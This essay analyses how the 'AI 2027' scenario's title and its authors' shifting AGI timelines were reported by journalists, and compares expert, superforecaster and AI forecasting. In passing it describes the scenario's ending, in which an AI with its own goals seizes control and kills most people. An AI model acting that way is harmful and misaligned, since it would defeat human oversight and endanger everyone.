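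That defence would be stronger if the generalists had changed their method. Forecasters who make small adjustments to historical base rates will keep underestimating progress for as long as it stays unusually fast. Specialists also follow unreleased models, flaws in benchmarks and the exact wording of milestones. But they are a small group and rely on much of the same evidence, and the AI Futures Project moved its own dates later by years in 2025 before moving them earlier again.

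The labels "expert" and "superforecaster" can also mislead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' date for an eight-hour time horizon was closer to the recent trend than the experts' date, and the experts included economists and policy researchers. For a coding milestone in the next two or three years, it seems reasonable to give people who study coding agents more weight than either group, perhaps twice as much. The case for giving them extra weight is weaker for dates in the late 2030s, where specialists have no special forecasting record and wars, investment and regulation will matter more.

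AI forecasting systems have recently become a third option. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that AI agents are now statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer contest while it was still running. The newsletter likens these results to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. It attributes the systems' success largely to how quickly and thoroughly they research historical base rates.

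That strength may not help with superhuman coders, where base rates have been a poor guide. The question is also long-term, and many versions of it are conditional on no slowdown. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail top superforecasters on such questions. They also say that telling a system to assume fast timelines are correct doesn't work, because it raises its estimates for everything related to AI without working out what the assumption implies.

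Asking an AI system for its forecast many times would add little. Copies of one model share their training and much of the same research, so their errors are probably very similar. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, a hundred runs provide about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasts.

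## How the year 2027 in the title shaped public reception

Although the forecasts together span a wide range of dates, public debate since April 2025 has often focused on 2027, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors put that year in the title of their scenario, "AI 2027". Some readers and journalists wrongly thought the forecasters were confident that superhuman AI would arrive that year. When the forecasters later changed their dates, journalists reported first a retreat and then a return to the original prediction.

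### How the year got into the title

The group began the first draft in January 2024. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its members' views, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2027, as it had been since late 2022, while Lifland's was 2038. The year in the title therefore came from Kokotajlo, the lead author, and was never a consensus.

Lifland explained Kokotajlo's reasoning on the AXRP podcast. To Kokotajlo, AI systems already seemed good at most things except long projects, which require them to notice mistakes and change course. Companies had done little training on such projects, so he thought a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough to fix this. He also thought that, if past trends continued, AI would reach the top score on every existing benchmark by 2027 at the latest.

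In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's work on benchmarks and gaps convinced him. The group considered setting the story a year later. Kokotajlo later said they decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time and would hardly have changed the scenario's implications.

When Scott Alexander launched the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, he subtitled his post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that it "would be annoying to change". Other team members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

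Kokotajlo and colleagues write in their foreword that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and that they wanted a dated story to show what that might look like. They found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they tried to be concrete, "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures". Alexander hoped that readers would come to find a three-to-five-year timeline plausible, or at least say specifically why they disagreed. Lifland later described the message about timing as "it could happen quickly".

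AI 2027 shows its authors' uncertainty about the ending more clearly than their uncertainty about the date. It has two endings. In one, companies keep racing and an AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone, and in the other, a slowdown lets humanity survive. Lifland says he and his coauthors worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Giving a single year could also make them look too confident, but both endings follow from the same story, in which AI takes over coding in early 2027.

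### Whether 2027 was the most likely year

On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the foreword describing 2027 as "our modal (most likely) year" at the time of publication and their medians as "somewhat longer". "Somewhat longer" is a fair description of Kokotajlo's median, which was 2028, but a less accurate one of Lifland's, which was 2031 for AGI.

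The authors have described the mode in different ways. In his launch post, Alexander attributed it to Kokotajlo alone. Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year, a weaker claim than the one in the note.

They have also applied it to different milestones. Alexander was writing about an intelligence explosion, and the note is about AGI. Elsewhere, Lifland has defined the modal year by the arrival of the superhuman coder. In the scenario, the coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year. Someone could consider 2027 the most likely year for the coder and still expect superintelligence later.

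One commenter in *Thoughts on AI 2027* wrote that nobody associated with the scenario, except perhaps Jurkovic, seemed to expect things to go as fast as it depicts. This doesn't contradict the authors' claim about the mode, because the mode can come well before the median. On a lognormal curve with a median of mid-2028, roughly Kokotajlo's view, the mode is in autumn 2027 if the log standard deviation is 0.5 and in autumn 2026 if it is 0.85. The claim is therefore believable, but readers can infer little from it about how likely 2027 was.

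The idea of a most likely outcome works even less well for a whole story. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. A story that always followed the most likely path would contain too few surprises, so the authors included some individually unlikely events. The result is better described as a plausible story set in a likely year than as the most likely future.

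### Attention and the "postponement" of 2025

By its authors' count, almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, and Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writes that Vice President JD Vance mentioned the scenario by name. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, reports only that Vance "appeared to reference" it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China.

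Marcus goes much further and claims that the United States built its AI policy, and much of its economy, around the idea that AGI was imminent. He thinks the White House took its cues from popular podcasts that promoted the scenario and refused to let him respond. He does not identify a decision that the scenario changed. Company leaders had been making similar predictions before April 2025, so the scenario's influence would be hard to separate from theirs.

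In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group's timelines, he wrote, were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now a bit longer still. His own estimate was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus presented this as an official postponement of the scenario and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry because he felt misled.

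Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved by about two years, but anyone who took the year in the title as his earlier median would have seen a three-year change. They would also have concluded that a prediction had failed, although 2027 was still more than a year away.

Marcus concluded from the post that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. He added, as his own view, that it would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. If Kokotajlo's median was mid-2030 and his uncertainty followed a lognormal curve with a log standard deviation of 0.85, he would have given AGI about a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and about a 33% chance by the end of Trump's term. Marcus's first claim is technically right, but it makes nearly even odds sound like agreement with a sceptic, and Kokotajlo's forecast does not support the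 second.

### The headlines of January 2026

The group released its new model at the end of December 2025, and several newspapers covered it in January. The AI Futures Project responded with a list of articles that it considered misleading. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The scenario did not predict this. It has two endings, and AI kills most people in only one of them, in 2030. The authors were also unsure whether an AI that seized control would kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance below 50% and recalls that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

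The new model gave no date for AI domination, as The Independent pointed out in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, but the Daily Mirror promised in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left" for humanity.

Some articles included caveats that their headlines left out. The Irish Examiner explained that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. The Independent also described 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, quoted Kokotajlo's post, and mentioned his uncertainty.

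The size of the delay was harder to report correctly. Several papers compared the most likely year from April 2025 with the date the new model gave with every input at its median. They also attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the model's website was showing results for Lifland's inputs and labelled them as Lifland's. The table shows how much the apparent delay depends on which dates are compared.

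| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | about 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence in the scenario and in the new model | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

The Independent reported a delay of about three years, which is close to the change in the medians. But the dates it gave for superintelligence, 2027 and 2034, are seven years apart.

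The forecasters were partly to blame. They acknowledged that they had not prominently reported their old medians or their new most likely year, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's results by default. One reader of their clarification suggested they adopt a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as intelligence analysts have tried to do.

Calling the revision a "delay" also obscures how much probability remained on 2027. Lifland told AXRP after the revision that he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Alexander's launch post had implied the same chance for the scenario's pace, so a reader who had understood that post would have had little reason to change their plans after the January news.

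Some coverage still treated 2027 as a prophecy. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* noted that Kokotajlo had consistently said the scenario was not one. But a few months later, in April 2026, Observer called 2027 "that prophesied AGI moment", even though the same article had just described the authors' conclusion as a claim about what was plausible.

### "In 2027 after all"

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues themselves put the year in the title of their update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In the text, they call a SAR in 2027 likely only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

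The title leaves out the condition, and "will happen" is stronger than "likely", even when softened by "looks like". Suppose "likely" means a 65% chance if there is no slowdown, and there is a 25% chance that a slowdown rules out a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that year. The overall chance is then about 49%, so the authors could stand by their headline and still think a SAR that year was slightly less likely than not.

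"After all" is also misleading, because it suggests that the group had predicted 2027, lost confidence and then returned to its prediction. The authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, and in January they had complained that newspapers made them sound confident about that year. Still, the November title's date was much closer to their views than the original title's, since in April 2025 Alexander had given progress that fast only about a 20% chance.

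Others shortened the forecast further. Patel introduced his debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil by reporting that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. A few paragraphs later, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The first statement doesn't support the second, because the chance could be above 50% by the end of 2028 but still below 50% by the end of 2027.

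Mother Jones gave more context. It quoted Kokotajlo saying that the explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all" and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". It then explained that even most people who worry about AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, and that nobody should treat them as inevitable.

### The case for and against one vivid year

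The best argument for a dated story is that it forces its authors to be specific. In an interview for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo accepted that a complete story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted predictions, but still considered it valuable. Both sides therefore accept Marcus's remark that the future will almost certainly differ from the scenario.

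The authors learned something about their own views by writing out the details. They tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem of AI's goals within a few months, but Lifland says they could not make one realistic because it required such favourable assumptions about geopolitics. They might never have noticed that difficulty if they had only argued for slowing down in the abstract.

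A dated story also lets other people check the forecast, and many have. But both benefits come from the dates inside the scenario, and its predictions about benchmarks and revenue would have been just as easy to grade under another title. The main thing the title could do was attract more attention.

Lifland believes the title helped make people focus on timelines more than the group had anticipated. He considers this good on the whole, because his impression is that many people realised AGI might come soon, although some fixated on 2027 or were annoyed that it was not the authors' median. He was also disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios, which the project had aimed to encourage. The title was not the only reason for the attention. Alexander had rewritten the text to make it more engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a great deal to the project's success.

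The title's main drawback is that it was likely to look wrong. Alexander estimated about an 80% chance that 2027 would end without the scenario's events happening. One critic warned in 2025 that if nothing dramatic had happened by 2028, people might dismiss concern about AI the way they dismissed the 2012 apocalypse in 2013. Lifland called the worry very reasonable and said the group probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at launch or taken the time to move the story to a later year.

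Lifland hesitated to add stronger disclaimers because he feared people unfamiliar with this kind of forecasting would dismiss the work as useless. The critic thought more disclaimers would make no difference, because the charts, footnotes and long research supplements made guesses look like firm results. If the critic is right, a year in the title does more harm on a heavily documented forecast than on an obvious piece of fiction.

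Other objections concern how people act if they believe the date. According to eWeek, some worry that dramatic timelines encourage fatalism. Marcus argues that the scenario works as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors think AGI is close. Both effects are plausible, but neither article measures them, and a scenario titled *AI 2030* might have had similar effects.

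An experiment could measure how much of the misunderstanding the title caused, which headlines and the authors' recollections can't show. Researchers could give readers the same scenario under a randomly assigned title, either *AI 2027*, *AI 2030* or one without a year, and ask what chance they think the authors give AGI by the end of 2027. They could then show everyone the same two-year revision and ask how much they trust the authors. If the title matters, readers of *AI 2027* should give higher probabilities and lose more trust. Adding Alexander's subtitle for half of each group would show whether a few words of doubt are enough to prevent this.

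At launch in April 2025, the authors mostly expected 2027 to pass without an intelligence explosion. That outcome would have made the title embarrassing but would hardly have been evidence against their forecasts. It would count more against the forecasts of November 2026, unless governments or companies had slowed development substantially. In that case, the forecasters would have to explain that their forecasts assumed no such slowdown, a condition they left out of their headline.
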